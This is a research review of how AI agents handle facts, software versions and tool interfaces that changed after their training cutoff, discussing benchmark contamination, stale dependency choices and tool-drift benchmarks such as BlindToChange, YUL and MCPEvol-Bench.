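Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with other companies' models on forecasting questions and found no significant drop at the relevant cutoff, though these comparisons could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. They then compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that couldn't have been contaminated, because related models had made them before the outcomes were known. In this comparison, GPT-5.5's relative performance fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (confidence interval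 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, but the result shows that the choice of comparison forecasts can matter a lot.

Items dated before and after the cutoff can also differ in kind, which makes scores harder to compare. In *AssayBench*, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which genes would matter in laboratory experiments that alter thousands of genes. On 19 experiments published after September 2025, the language models' scores fell further than those of a small model trained only on the benchmark's older experiments. The researchers consider this consistent with memorisation. In an analysis of Gemini 3 Pro's scores, citation counts explained most of the apparent effect of publication date, presumably because people write more about well-known experiments.

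But 17 of the 19 new experiments measured molecular outputs, compared with about 12% of the main test set, and the researchers suspect that such experiments are harder to predict. The small model's score also had less room to fall, because it was 0.057 on the main test set, compared with 0.157 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Benchmarks that keep adding items

Contamination has already made SWE-bench Verified, a major test of coding agents, much less useful. The test consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects, with hidden tests that check the agent's code. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

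OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns for each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number.

Many of the tests were faulty too. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned. An agent is unlikely to work out such a name, so remembering it is especially valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter called edit_only, which the hidden tests required.

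OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the public part of the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Some benchmarks continuously collect new tasks to try to avoid contamination. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system that finds tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, sets up the software needed to run them and checks that the tests work. The system had collected more than 21,000 Python tasks by the time of the paper. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses a smaller, curated set, and Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, lists 860 such tasks.

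Each new batch is small. According to AI-Radar, the January 2026 ranking used 48 tasks from the previous month. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% of them and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 51.7%, a difference of about half a task. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the organisers have since moved to larger batches, with 110 tasks for March to May 2026. Larger batches make scores more precise, but the oldest tasks in each batch have been public for longer by the time anyone uses them.

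Comparing one batch with the next is also risky. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the organisers replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text in the model's context when they changed the tasks. The article says the top six models were 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and nearly six points apart on the new tasks, and treats this as a sign that contamination had hidden real differences. Contamination may have contributed, but equally good models will also get different scores by chance on a small batch.

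LiveCodeBench has grown to 1,055 dated problems, but most of them are now older than most models. When *CurveShift* (2026) kept only results on problems newer than the model's release, about 15% of the results remained. Newer contest collections include LiveCodeBench Pro and LiveOIBench. InteractBench's developers plan to add problems twice a year, and AssayBench's developers plan to add experiments every quarter.

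### How answers can still leak

A developer may give only a vague cutoff or none. Zhang and Stadie could date the cutoff of one Qwen3.5 model only to the year 2026. They had to place their dividing line in July 2025, so the model might have seen answers to items on both sides, and an equal advantage on both sides would have cancelled out in the comparison. A similar problem arises when the true cutoff is later than the stated one, because some of the supposedly new items are then in the training data. Testers can move the assumed date by a month or two to see whether the result holds.

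The stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Developers then train the model further, sometimes on newer material. This is a reason to follow *CurveShift* and count an item as new only if it appeared after the model's release. But this stricter rule leaves fewer items, and each model's items come from a different period, so scores are harder to compare between models.

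A new item may also contain an old problem, because contest organisers reuse standard techniques and programmers repeat the same mistakes across projects. In these cases, the item's date is a poor guide to when its solution became public. The closing date of a forecasting question can be similarly misleading, since an election question may officially close weeks after everyone knows who won.

Many agents can search the web, so an agent could pass a test of "unseen" tasks by finding the published fix or the original paper. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the FIRE-Bench logs and found no agent that had looked up the study it was supposed to rediscover. They note that they had no technical way to block particular websites for the commercial agents they tested.

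In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could propose research ideas like those in 277 machine learning papers published in 2026. They disabled internet access, hid the paper in question and had every agent search the same offline database, restricted to work from before 1 January 2026. This stops agents from finding the target papers through search, but a model may already have been trained on them. Their own system runs on Qwen3.6-27B, whose training data may include some of the papers if it extends into 2026, as that of the earlier Qwen3.5 model apparently does.

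### New items that fit old expectations

Even if none of the test items appeared in the training data, a correct answer shows only that the agent didn't memorise it. The agent may have had no reason to revise anything it believed.

AssayBench includes a simple baseline that uses no information about an experiment except its general category. It ranks genes by how often they mattered in experiments of that category published before 2021. On experiments published after 2021, it scored 0.133, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.147 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.157. The baseline did nearly as well as the best models because many of the same genes mattered again in the later experiments, even though the results of those experiments were new.

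Much the same is probably true of new programming tasks. A bug reported in January 2026 usually occurs in a language the model knows well, and often in a project whose code and conventions were in its training data. An agent can fix the bug by relying entirely on what it learned in training, so it could score highly without ever updating its beliefs. To find out whether agents update, testers need tasks in which something the model learned has changed since the cutoff, such as a function that now takes different inputs, so that the remembered answer is wrong.

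## Facts and software versions the model has not seen

To test whether an agent can replace an outdated belief, the tester starts with an old fact that the model learned in training and a new fact that is true now. The tester can give the agent a source that states the new fact, leave the agent to find one, or withhold the new fact, and then check which fact the agent's answer or action fits. If it fits the old one, the tester can check the log to see what went wrong. The agent may never have looked for the new fact, may have found it and rejected it, or may have accepted it and gone back to the old one later in the task.

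### Whether the agent looks

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, took their pairs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used 2,078 deaths and 751 cases of officials leaving office from February to June 2026, after the reported cutoffs of all eight models they tested.

One of the deaths was computer scientist Tony Hoare's, in March 2026. A direct question is whether Hoare is alive, and an indirect one is which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book on programming languages. An agent with a search tool fails the indirect question if it suggests Hoare. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person in all three attempts with search turned off, so they knew it would recommend that person from memory.

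The table gives accuracy on the deaths, in percent, when all the models used the same search tool. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has no low-effort score because it kept calling tools without giving an answer.

| Model | Direct, high effort | Indirect, low effort | Indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0 | 26.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 |
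| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 31.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100.0 | – | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 86.5 |

The agents could nearly always find the change when asked about it, but many recommended people who had died when they weren't asked. The difference between the two cases was smaller for officials. The researchers suspect that models more readily check who holds an office because officeholders change routinely.

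A model could also pass an indirect question by luck. A person it recommends 80% of the time has a 51% chance of getting through the filter, and would then be missing from a fifth of later answers even if the model learned nothing. Such lucky passes seem to have been rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort skipped the search on 56.5% of the 200 questions about deaths that were given to five models. It was right on 80.5% of the questions where it searched and on 35.5% overall, so about one of its 113 runs without a search succeeded.

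Claude Opus 4.7 also did badly because it often didn't search. When it searched at least twice, it answered about 79% of questions correctly, close to the other models. But at low effort it didn't search on 68% of the questions about deaths. Higher effort helped most models mainly by getting them to search. On average, it reduced failures without a relevant search by 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points.

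Some searches reinforced outdated beliefs. An agent that looks up the recent public appearances of someone who has died will probably find events from before the death, which seem to confirm that the person is alive.

Phukan and colleagues suggest that an agent should decide what to check by considering both how likely a fact is to have changed and how much the answer depends on it. By that standard, it would have been well worth checking whether Hoare was still alive, since a man of 92 has well over a 10% chance of dying within a year. But an agent can check only the assumptions it identifies. In the researchers' example, a safari reserve stays open during a drought that has driven the animals elsewhere, and an agent that confirms only the opening hours will still recommend it.

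### Knowing the date and the cutoff

The prompt in these runs gave the agents the date and the model's training cutoff, and told them to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive. The agents apparently didn't consider a request for someone to write a foreword time-sensitive.

Without a date in the prompt, a model has to estimate the current year, as Gemini 3 did when it did not accept that it was 2025. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that after fine-tuning, models settle on a year within one year of their training data cutoff. That estimate is reasonable at the cutoff but becomes less accurate the longer the model is in use.

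The same study distinguishes a model's declarative notion of the present, acquired in the later stages of training, from its associative notion, acquired from patterns of language in pretraining. Existing methods for updating the declarative notion didn't change the associative one. A model might therefore give the right year when asked but still complete a task as if it were an earlier year. This would fit the failures in *BlindToChange*, although low effort alone explains many of them.

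An agent deciding whether to search also needs to know which facts it already has. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 and three other models answer questions about dated facts and, in a separate task, state whether they know each of 2,226 facts. If a model is about as accurate on facts it claims to know as on facts it denies knowing, its claims don't help determine when it should search.

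### Old calls and old versions

Software libraries supply many pairs of old and new facts, because developers usually announce a replacement when they retire a function. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) collects 830 pairs from 33 libraries. It includes a pair only if the notes for a single release name both the old function and its replacement.

An agent that writes the old call is more likely to notice the change if the library has removed the function than if the function still works. Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, removed DataFrame.append in 2023, so a program that uses it with a newer version stops with an error. Current models have probably read about that removal, but if a library removed a function after a model's cutoff, an agent that ran its code would see the error and could look up the replacement. Before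 removing a function, though, developers often deprecate it, which means they advise against using it while it still works. The agent's program then passes its tests, and the agent has little reason to doubt what it remembers.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) uses tasks in which a current function and a deprecated one both still run. It scores each program twice, once accepting either function (lenient) and once accepting only the current one (strict). When the task was to move code between library versions, the method that did best under strict scoring got 50.0%, and the same method got 80.5% under lenient scoring. So about three in ten of its answers worked only because the old function hadn't been removed yet.

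The first version-specific benchmarks are now out of date. *GitChameleon* (2024) had 116 Python problems, each tied to a specific library version and checked by running the code. Most of the versions dated from 2021 to 2023, and the benchmark deliberately used versions the models had been trained on, so it tested whether a model could pick the right version from memory. *CodeUpdateArena*, another early benchmark, used invented changes instead.

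*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) added agents and commercial coding assistants. Some systems write the program in one attempt, some can consult retrieved documents, and some see the results of visible tests and try again. A program counts as correct if it passes a separate set of hidden tests. Comparing these systems can show how much of a failure comes from lacking documentation and how much from never running the code.

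Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether agents choose current versions when nobody mentions versions. A typical task asks for a Python project that does heavy matrix computations. The agent decides whether to use a library such as NumPy and which release to declare. There were 60 tasks across six package systems, and each agent did every task three times. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

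The researchers called a version stale if the agent's declaration ruled out the latest release as of 2 October 2026. They left out runs in which the agent didn't use the expected library.

| Package system | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
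| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The low rates in the last four systems are weak evidence of what the models know, because those systems have commands that fetch the latest release, and an agent that uses them needs no version number. GitHub Actions, which automates jobs such as testing code, has no such command, and both agents typed a version from memory every time, such as version 4 of a common component that had reached 7.0.1.

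Maven accounts for nearly all the difference between the agents. Opus checked the online registry before writing its file in 24 of 30 Maven runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. Excluding Maven and GitHub Actions, the stale rates are 7% for Opus and 6% for DeepSeek.

These rates overstate how often the agents made a mistake, because a stale version isn't always the wrong choice. Both agents sometimes picked an older release on purpose, for compatibility with other software. Some teams also wait a few days before adopting any release, in case it is faulty or malicious. But it is hard to call it caution when an agent uses a component three major versions behind without ever looking up the current one.

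### Whether the agent believes what it finds

In one run, DeepSeek looked up a library that connects Java programs to MySQL databases and saw that the latest release was 26.7.0. It chose 9.7.0 instead, "for predictability". The version number had jumped from 9 to 26 because the developers had just switched to a new numbering scheme. An agent might reasonably have suspected an error in the registry, but DeepSeek could have checked the release notes before choosing the more familiar number.

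DeepSeek also made the opposite mistake of trusting a source too readily. In two runs, it queried a search service with an outdated index and accepted old releases of two libraries as the newest without checking a second source.

Sharma and colleagues built a tool, also called YUL, that checks every version an agent declares. If the version is stale, the tool blocks the change and names the release to use. In the runs where this happened, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. This is a good result for security, but weaker evidence about what the agents believed, because the tool also rejects every further attempt to use the old version. An agent that still preferred the old release would have had to switch or abandon the library. A test of belief would need a tool that states the new version but lets the agent use any version.

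*BlindToChange* classifies a failure as a reasoning error if the agent had evidence of the death or departure in its context and recommended the person anyway. For deaths, such errors can't have been the main problem, because in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75% of failures involved no search or an unrelated one. For officials, the failures were spread more evenly among not searching, searching badly and disregarding the evidence.

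*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote, reviews a 2024 experiment that suggests why offices might be harder to correct. Researchers gave models passages that contradicted facts learned in training. The models were more likely to give up facts that never change than facts that change often, even though the facts that change often are the ones that most need correcting.

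The results from the 2024 models and those from 2026 together suggest that an agent may be quicker to look up who holds an office than whether someone is alive, but slower to accept the answer about the office. This is still a guess, because the 2024 models are long out of date and answered questions about passages chosen for them.

### New material in the prompt

If the tester puts the new facts in the prompt, a wrong answer can't be due to a failure to search. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents. Experts wrote the documents so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. Some are invented, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. Some are altered versions of real material, with changed historical events or scientific definitions. Others come from very recent or obscure sources, such as manuals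 for newly released products.

GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of tasks without the documents and 23.7% with them, the best result of the ten models in the study. With the documents, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, and the average was 17.2%. In the terms used earlier, the result without the documents is a no-feedback score and the result with them is a told-the-rules score. The no-feedback score is close to zero, so the documents clearly matter, but the told-the-rules score is surprisingly low for models that have all the information they need.

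Newer models had barely improved on this by July 2026. According to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), a Chinese technology article on the release of Tencent's Hy3 model, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.8% and Hy3 scored 23.8%. The figures come from Tencent, which also helped create the benchmark.

The scores understate how many requirements the models met, because a model must meet every requirement to solve a task, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. A model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only about half the tasks. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) reran GPT-5.1 at medium effort and found that it met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single requirement.

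In about three quarters of those near misses, GPT-5.1 broke a local rule about how to answer, such as a required order or a prescribed label. Suppose a document says a log must contain an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. A model that reports the missing number in its own words fails the task. The user's question usually doesn't mention such rules, so the model has to find them in the document.

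Zhong and colleagues therefore had the model list the document's rules before answering, then check its draft against the list and correct it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. None of twelve other methods, including several that retrieve relevant passages, improved on GPT-5.1's ordinary score by more than a point. The models evidently could find most of the rules when asked to list them.

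It is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from old beliefs. Dou and colleagues classified 55.3% of GPT-5.1's failures as ignoring something in the document and 61.5% as misusing it, with many failures in both groups. A model may ignore a rule because it remembers a different one or because it overlooked the sentence. It has no old answer for the invented legal system, but it does have one for an altered scientific definition. Comparing scores on invented and altered documents of similar difficulty would show how much the old answer interferes.

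A prompt made up of everyday records may contain both the old fact and the new one. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test with 405 tasks, includes notes and revision histories in which outdated entries appear alongside current ones. In one task, a book club changes the date and place of a dinner several times in a long group chat, and the model has to work out the final plan. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 19.3% of tasks, the most of ten models, and the average was 13.8%. Models often confused who had said what, so these failures too have several possible causes.

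### Going back to the old fact

An agent can look up a new fact, use it correctly and later revert to the old one. This is harder to catch than a failure to search, because the agent's early steps in the log are correct.

CL-bench offers some indirect evidence that new information loses its influence on a model's answers. Models solved fewer tasks as their inputs got longer. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the documentation for an invented drone delivery system and a request to launch using a function that didn't exist. It correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative delivery plan left out a mandatory airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned an error code connected with that step. The model can't have been reverting to an old belief about the drones, since it had none.

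A tester could measure reversion directly by giving an agent a programming task that uses a renamed function in many places and recording which name the agent writes each time. The old name would have to keep working, because otherwise each error message would remind the agent of the change. The documentation would also have to stay in the agent's context throughout.

Even a small tendency to revert to the old name would matter in long tasks. An agent that writes the new name correctly 98% of the time, independently at each use, has a 33% chance of writing the old one at least once in 20 uses. The same agent would score 98% on a short test that requires only one call to the function.

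## Tools and interfaces that have visibly changed

An agent that writes code from memory may never learn that a library has changed. It is better informed about its own tools, because the harness usually shows it a current description of each one, including any new name or extra input. Researchers use such changes to test whether agents follow the current descriptions or their own expectations. But a changed set of tools is often also harder to use, and most of these tests don't separate the effect of the change from the effect of the added difficulty.

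### What an agent sees of a tool

A tool's schema gives the tool's name, its purpose and its parameters, which are the inputs it accepts. For example, one tool for booking Chinese trains is named get-tickets and has a parameter called fromStation, which takes the name or code of the departure station. To use a tool, the agent writes a call containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter. It never sees the program that carries out the call.

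Many agents get their tools from MCP servers. When an agent's harness connects to one, the server sends the schemas of all its tools, and the harness puts them in the model's context. A developer can therefore add a tool on Monday, and every agent that connects on Tuesday will see it. (A developer can also change what a tool does and leave the schema alone, which no agent can see by reading.)

Visible changes can affect the list of tools, a tool's parameters or the wording of a description. For an agent that acts on old knowledge, the most important thing is whether the old call still works. It does if the developer has only added a tool, added an optional parameter or reworded a description, but it generally fails if the developer has removed the tool, renamed a parameter or added a required one.

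### How often tools change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remotely hosted MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The researchers attribute the decline to compatibility problems that arose as the servers evolved. Abandoned servers can produce the same errors, though, so the decline doesn't measure how fast the servers' tools change.

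The release histories of 515 servers contain 9,273 versions, or about 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the servers' first versions and withdrawn another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. Later versions also tended to have more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions. Of the six most common kinds of change, only replacing a tool outright would be likely to break a call written for an earlier version.

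### How MCPEvol-Bench changes its servers

Old versions of MCP servers often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated the changes. They chose 123 servers that need no private access key, with 1,272 tools in total. The model DeepSeek-Chat wrote 201 tasks for these servers, such as finding a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai and adding it to a travel list. A typical task gives the agent 26 tools and takes about four tool calls.

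Claude Opus 4.5 then rewrote the servers' code. In each round it chose one of 11 kinds of change, which the researchers call mutation operators, and DeepSeek-Chat tested whether the altered tool worked. Every task comes with the original servers, the servers after three rounds and the servers after five.

Twelve models attempted the tasks, and DeepSeek-Chat graded how fully they fulfilled each one, from 1 to 10. Human experts ranked the runs of three leading models in a similar order, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

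| Model | Original | Three rounds | Five rounds | Change | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −0.38 | 6.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −1.04 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −0.99 | 5.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −0.96 | 4.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −0.77 | 3.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +0.11 | 4.45 |
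| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +0.09 | 3.56 |

The three strongest models started with almost equal scores, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 14% of their scores and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 5%. The weakest models' scores hardly changed, probably because these models were already failing most of the tasks.

The stability score is the researchers' measure of adaptability. For each task, they take the agent's scores on the three versions and subtract the standard deviation from the mean:

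stability score = mean − standard deviation

On a single task, an agent that scores 8 on every version gets 8, and one that scores 9, 5 and 9 gets its mean of 7.67 minus the standard deviation of 2.31, or about 5.4. These results are then averaged over all tasks.

The measure penalises all variation in scores, including improvement and chance variation. An agent that improves from 5 to 7 to 9 gets the same score as one that declines from 9 to 7 to 5. GPT-5.4's mean across the three versions is 6.74 and its stability score is 5.20, so the standard deviation on a typical task was about 1.5. If every task had followed the average decline, the standard deviation would have been about 0.5. Most of the penalty therefore comes from tasks whose scores moved in different ways, and some of those scores would have changed even on unchanged servers. Running the agent three times on the original servers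 would show how many.

### Why added tools hurt more than removed ones

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the decline in the three strongest models. Nine of the 11 kinds had a negative effect. The table lists the effects of six and whether a call written for the old version should still work.

| Change | Old call still works? | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
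| Add a tool | Yes | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and reword related descriptions | Yes | −0.90 |
| Reword a tool's description | Yes | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its function to another | No | −0.13 |
| Remove parameters | Perhaps not | +0.08 |
| Replace a tool | No | +0.10 |

Changes that break old calls do less damage than changes such as an added tool, which an agent could ignore without losing anything. This is the opposite of what should happen if agents were failing because they relied on the old version.

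The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The researchers divided each change in score equally among all the operators applied to a server, so a decline caused by one operator can be partly attributed to another. The effect attributed to adding a tool is even larger than the three models' average total decline of 0.80. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, but testing each operator separately could change it too.

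The removals were also mild by design. The instructions for removing a tool required Claude Opus 4.5 to build that tool's function into another tool, and the general instructions recommended removal for redundant content. The finding that removal does little harm therefore applies only when the agent loses nothing it needs.

The errors point the same way as the operators. Agents made no significantly greater number of badly formed calls or wrong choices of tool after the changes, although these are the mistakes to expect from an agent with an outdated schema in mind. Planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%. (The paper gives the two increases as 34.1% and 35.6% but is inconsistent about which belongs to which.)

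In one run, GPT-5.4 searched for trains from Hangzhou to Beijing. The altered get-tickets tool had two new optional parameters, a minimum and a maximum price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains, and its grade for the task fell from 10 to 4. The agent noticed the new parameters but didn't need to use them, since the old call without prices would have worked.

Another run looks more like a return to old knowledge. A user asked for a web page listing the five latest papers on robots and other physically embodied AI. After a change to the description of a tool for fetching web pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added invalid settings to the search address, and the search failed. The agent then published a page of older papers, several from 2023, though it told the user that it couldn't get the latest ones. It fell back on this knowledge after the error, which the knowledge hadn't caused.

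### What the test can't show

Each run in MCPEvol-Bench started fresh with the current schemas, so the agents had never used the original servers when they were tested on the altered ones. A model may have read some of the servers' public code in training, but the researchers didn't test for that. An agent that has used neither version is unaffected by which came first. The scores therefore compare performance on two sets of tools, and one set may be harder.

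The tasks may also suit the original servers better, because DeepSeek-Chat wrote them based on the original tools and the researchers kept only tasks that passed checks on those tools.

A further experiment makes this explanation more likely. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 86 tasks using 50 real historical versions of the servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.33 and 6.47, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.40 and 7.10. The researchers take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same trouble as simulated ones. But the historical versions came first, so the real changes would have raised the agents' scores. In both experiments, the agents did best with the tools for which DeepSeek-Chat had written the tasks. Writing a second set of tasks for the altered servers, and trying those on the originals, would show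 how much this affects the scores.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with extra components on the servers that had gone through five rounds of change. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.60 with a component for reflecting on mistakes, to 6.52 with one for planning and to 6.71 with memory. Memory recovered nearly half of the 0.99 points that GPT-5.4 had lost. However, the researchers report no scores for these components on the original servers, so it is unclear whether memory helps GPT-5.4 handle change or improves its performance on any server.

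To measure reliance on the old version, a tester has to give some agents experience with it. One group would practise on the old servers and another on the new ones for the same amount of time. Both groups would then attempt the same tasks on both versions. If the new version is merely harder, both groups will do worse on it. If old knowledge interferes, each group will do better on the version it practised on. A third group with no practice would show whether outdated experience is worse than none.

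*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in an online shop that a program alters. The program first adds a capability, then adds shortcuts between existing pieces of information, then withdraws something. Some agents received a record of work on an earlier version of the shop, either in full or as a summary. Most of them made fewer tool calls than agents without a record, but didn't complete more of their tasks, and some completed fewer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and benefited from both kinds of record. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full record but got worse with the summary, possibly because the summary made withdrawn tools seem available.

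This suggests that old experience can mislead an agent. But no agents received a record of the current version, so it is hard to tell whether the records failed because they were out of date or because long records distract agents in general.

The agents without records showed almost the opposite pattern to that in MCPEvol-Bench. GPT-5 passed 56% of its task stages in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% after the shortcuts and 45% after the withdrawal. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 49%, 46%, 62% and 37%. Four of the five models did worse after the withdrawal than in the original shop. GPT-5's tool calls per task also rose from 8 to 21, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use withdrawn tools.

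The two benchmarks don't really conflict, since withdrawing a tool in the shop can remove a capability that no other tool provides. The program also generates new tasks for each version, so the scores before and after a change come from different tasks. An agent's gain from the shortcuts may be partly due to easier tasks.

### New wording, new names and one extra tool

Some interface changes leave the tools themselves unchanged. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested three of these separately in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They added an outdated example to a tool's description, renamed parameters in the input schema, or listed an extra tool with a description similar to the right tool's. They also renamed the parameters in the answer key, so the model had to use the new names.

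The changes are artificial, but the researchers compared them with 11 entries in the public change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries directly matched the artificial changes to descriptions and parameters, three resembled the extra tool, and two were larger reorganisations that the study doesn't cover.

The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It had to write a single correct call for each of 300 requests in group conversations.

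| Change | Before | After | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Parameter names only | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| One extra tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

The "before" scores all come from the same unchanged requests, yet they vary by a point from run to run. New descriptions and new names changed the scores by about the same amount. The model evidently had little difficulty using a new name given in the schema.

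The extra tool accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance, as in MCPEvol-Bench. Each request in this set originally came with exactly one tool, so adding a second forced the model to choose. The drop is therefore better evidence of trouble choosing between tools than of reliance on an old interface.

The researchers then added a program that checks each call against the schema. If the call is invalid, the program sends the model a description of the error and a request for a correction. With all three changes in place, the program raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the conversations from 71.7% to 81.3%. On 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where the changes were more severe, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, simply asking the model again gained only one or two points.

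Most of the failures were easy to detect. The changes made the model fail 45 leaderboard requests that it had previously got right, and all 45 failures were invalid or incomplete calls. Many lacked even a tool name. The program corrected 33 of the 45. An agent in ordinary use would normally get an error message and could try again, so a test that allows only one call exaggerates the harm from visible changes.

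Results for other models were mixed. GPT-4o-mini, an old model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on the leaderboard requests. The program corrected just 1 of Llama 4 Scout's 11 new failures because the model so often left out the tool's name. Mistral Small 3.2's slight apparent improvement after the changes to the conversation requests was largely due to the marking, which had rejected correct answers over formatting.

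Neither this study nor MCPEvol-Bench includes a model newer than GPT-5.4. *AgentPerturb* does, but it altered users' requests, written procedures and notes from earlier work as well as tools. For each of these four, it left something out, added something irrelevant or put in something false. Across all 12 combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on 25 professional tasks fell from 85.5 to 80.6, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 81.0 to 68.2. So newer models still do worse when their inputs change, but these averages don't show how much of the drop is due to tools.

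The researchers broke down the results by type of tool change only for Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. Its success rate fell by 21.1 percentage points when a tool's description became false, by 5.3 when a tool disappeared and by 4.3 when they added a tool that didn't exist. These figures come from 19, 19 and 23 runs, so they amount to net losses of four, one and one tasks.

Even if the pattern is real, it isn't a sign that the agents relied on old knowledge. According to one false description, a tool for reading text files could open only certain types. An agent that believed this might have given up, but one that trusted its general experience of such tools and tried the file anyway would have succeeded.

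### One website in six designs

Agents that use websites face visible changes too. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Five imitate different periods from about 2000 to the mid-2020s, and the sixth is a plain modern layout. An early version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents, while a recent version of the news site hides the search box behind an icon. The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in every design, which makes 1,386 tasks in total.

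People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design, which shows that a person can use any of them. It doesn't quite prove that the designs are equally difficult, because participants tried most tasks in one design and repeated only the hard or failed ones in all six.

The agents running on small open models did far worse. A redesign changes the look of a page much more than its code. Results for Qwen-3 VL 8B, which can work from either text or images, depended heavily on which it used. Its success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across the designs when it read the pages' code, and from 2.6% to 21.4% when it used screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links.

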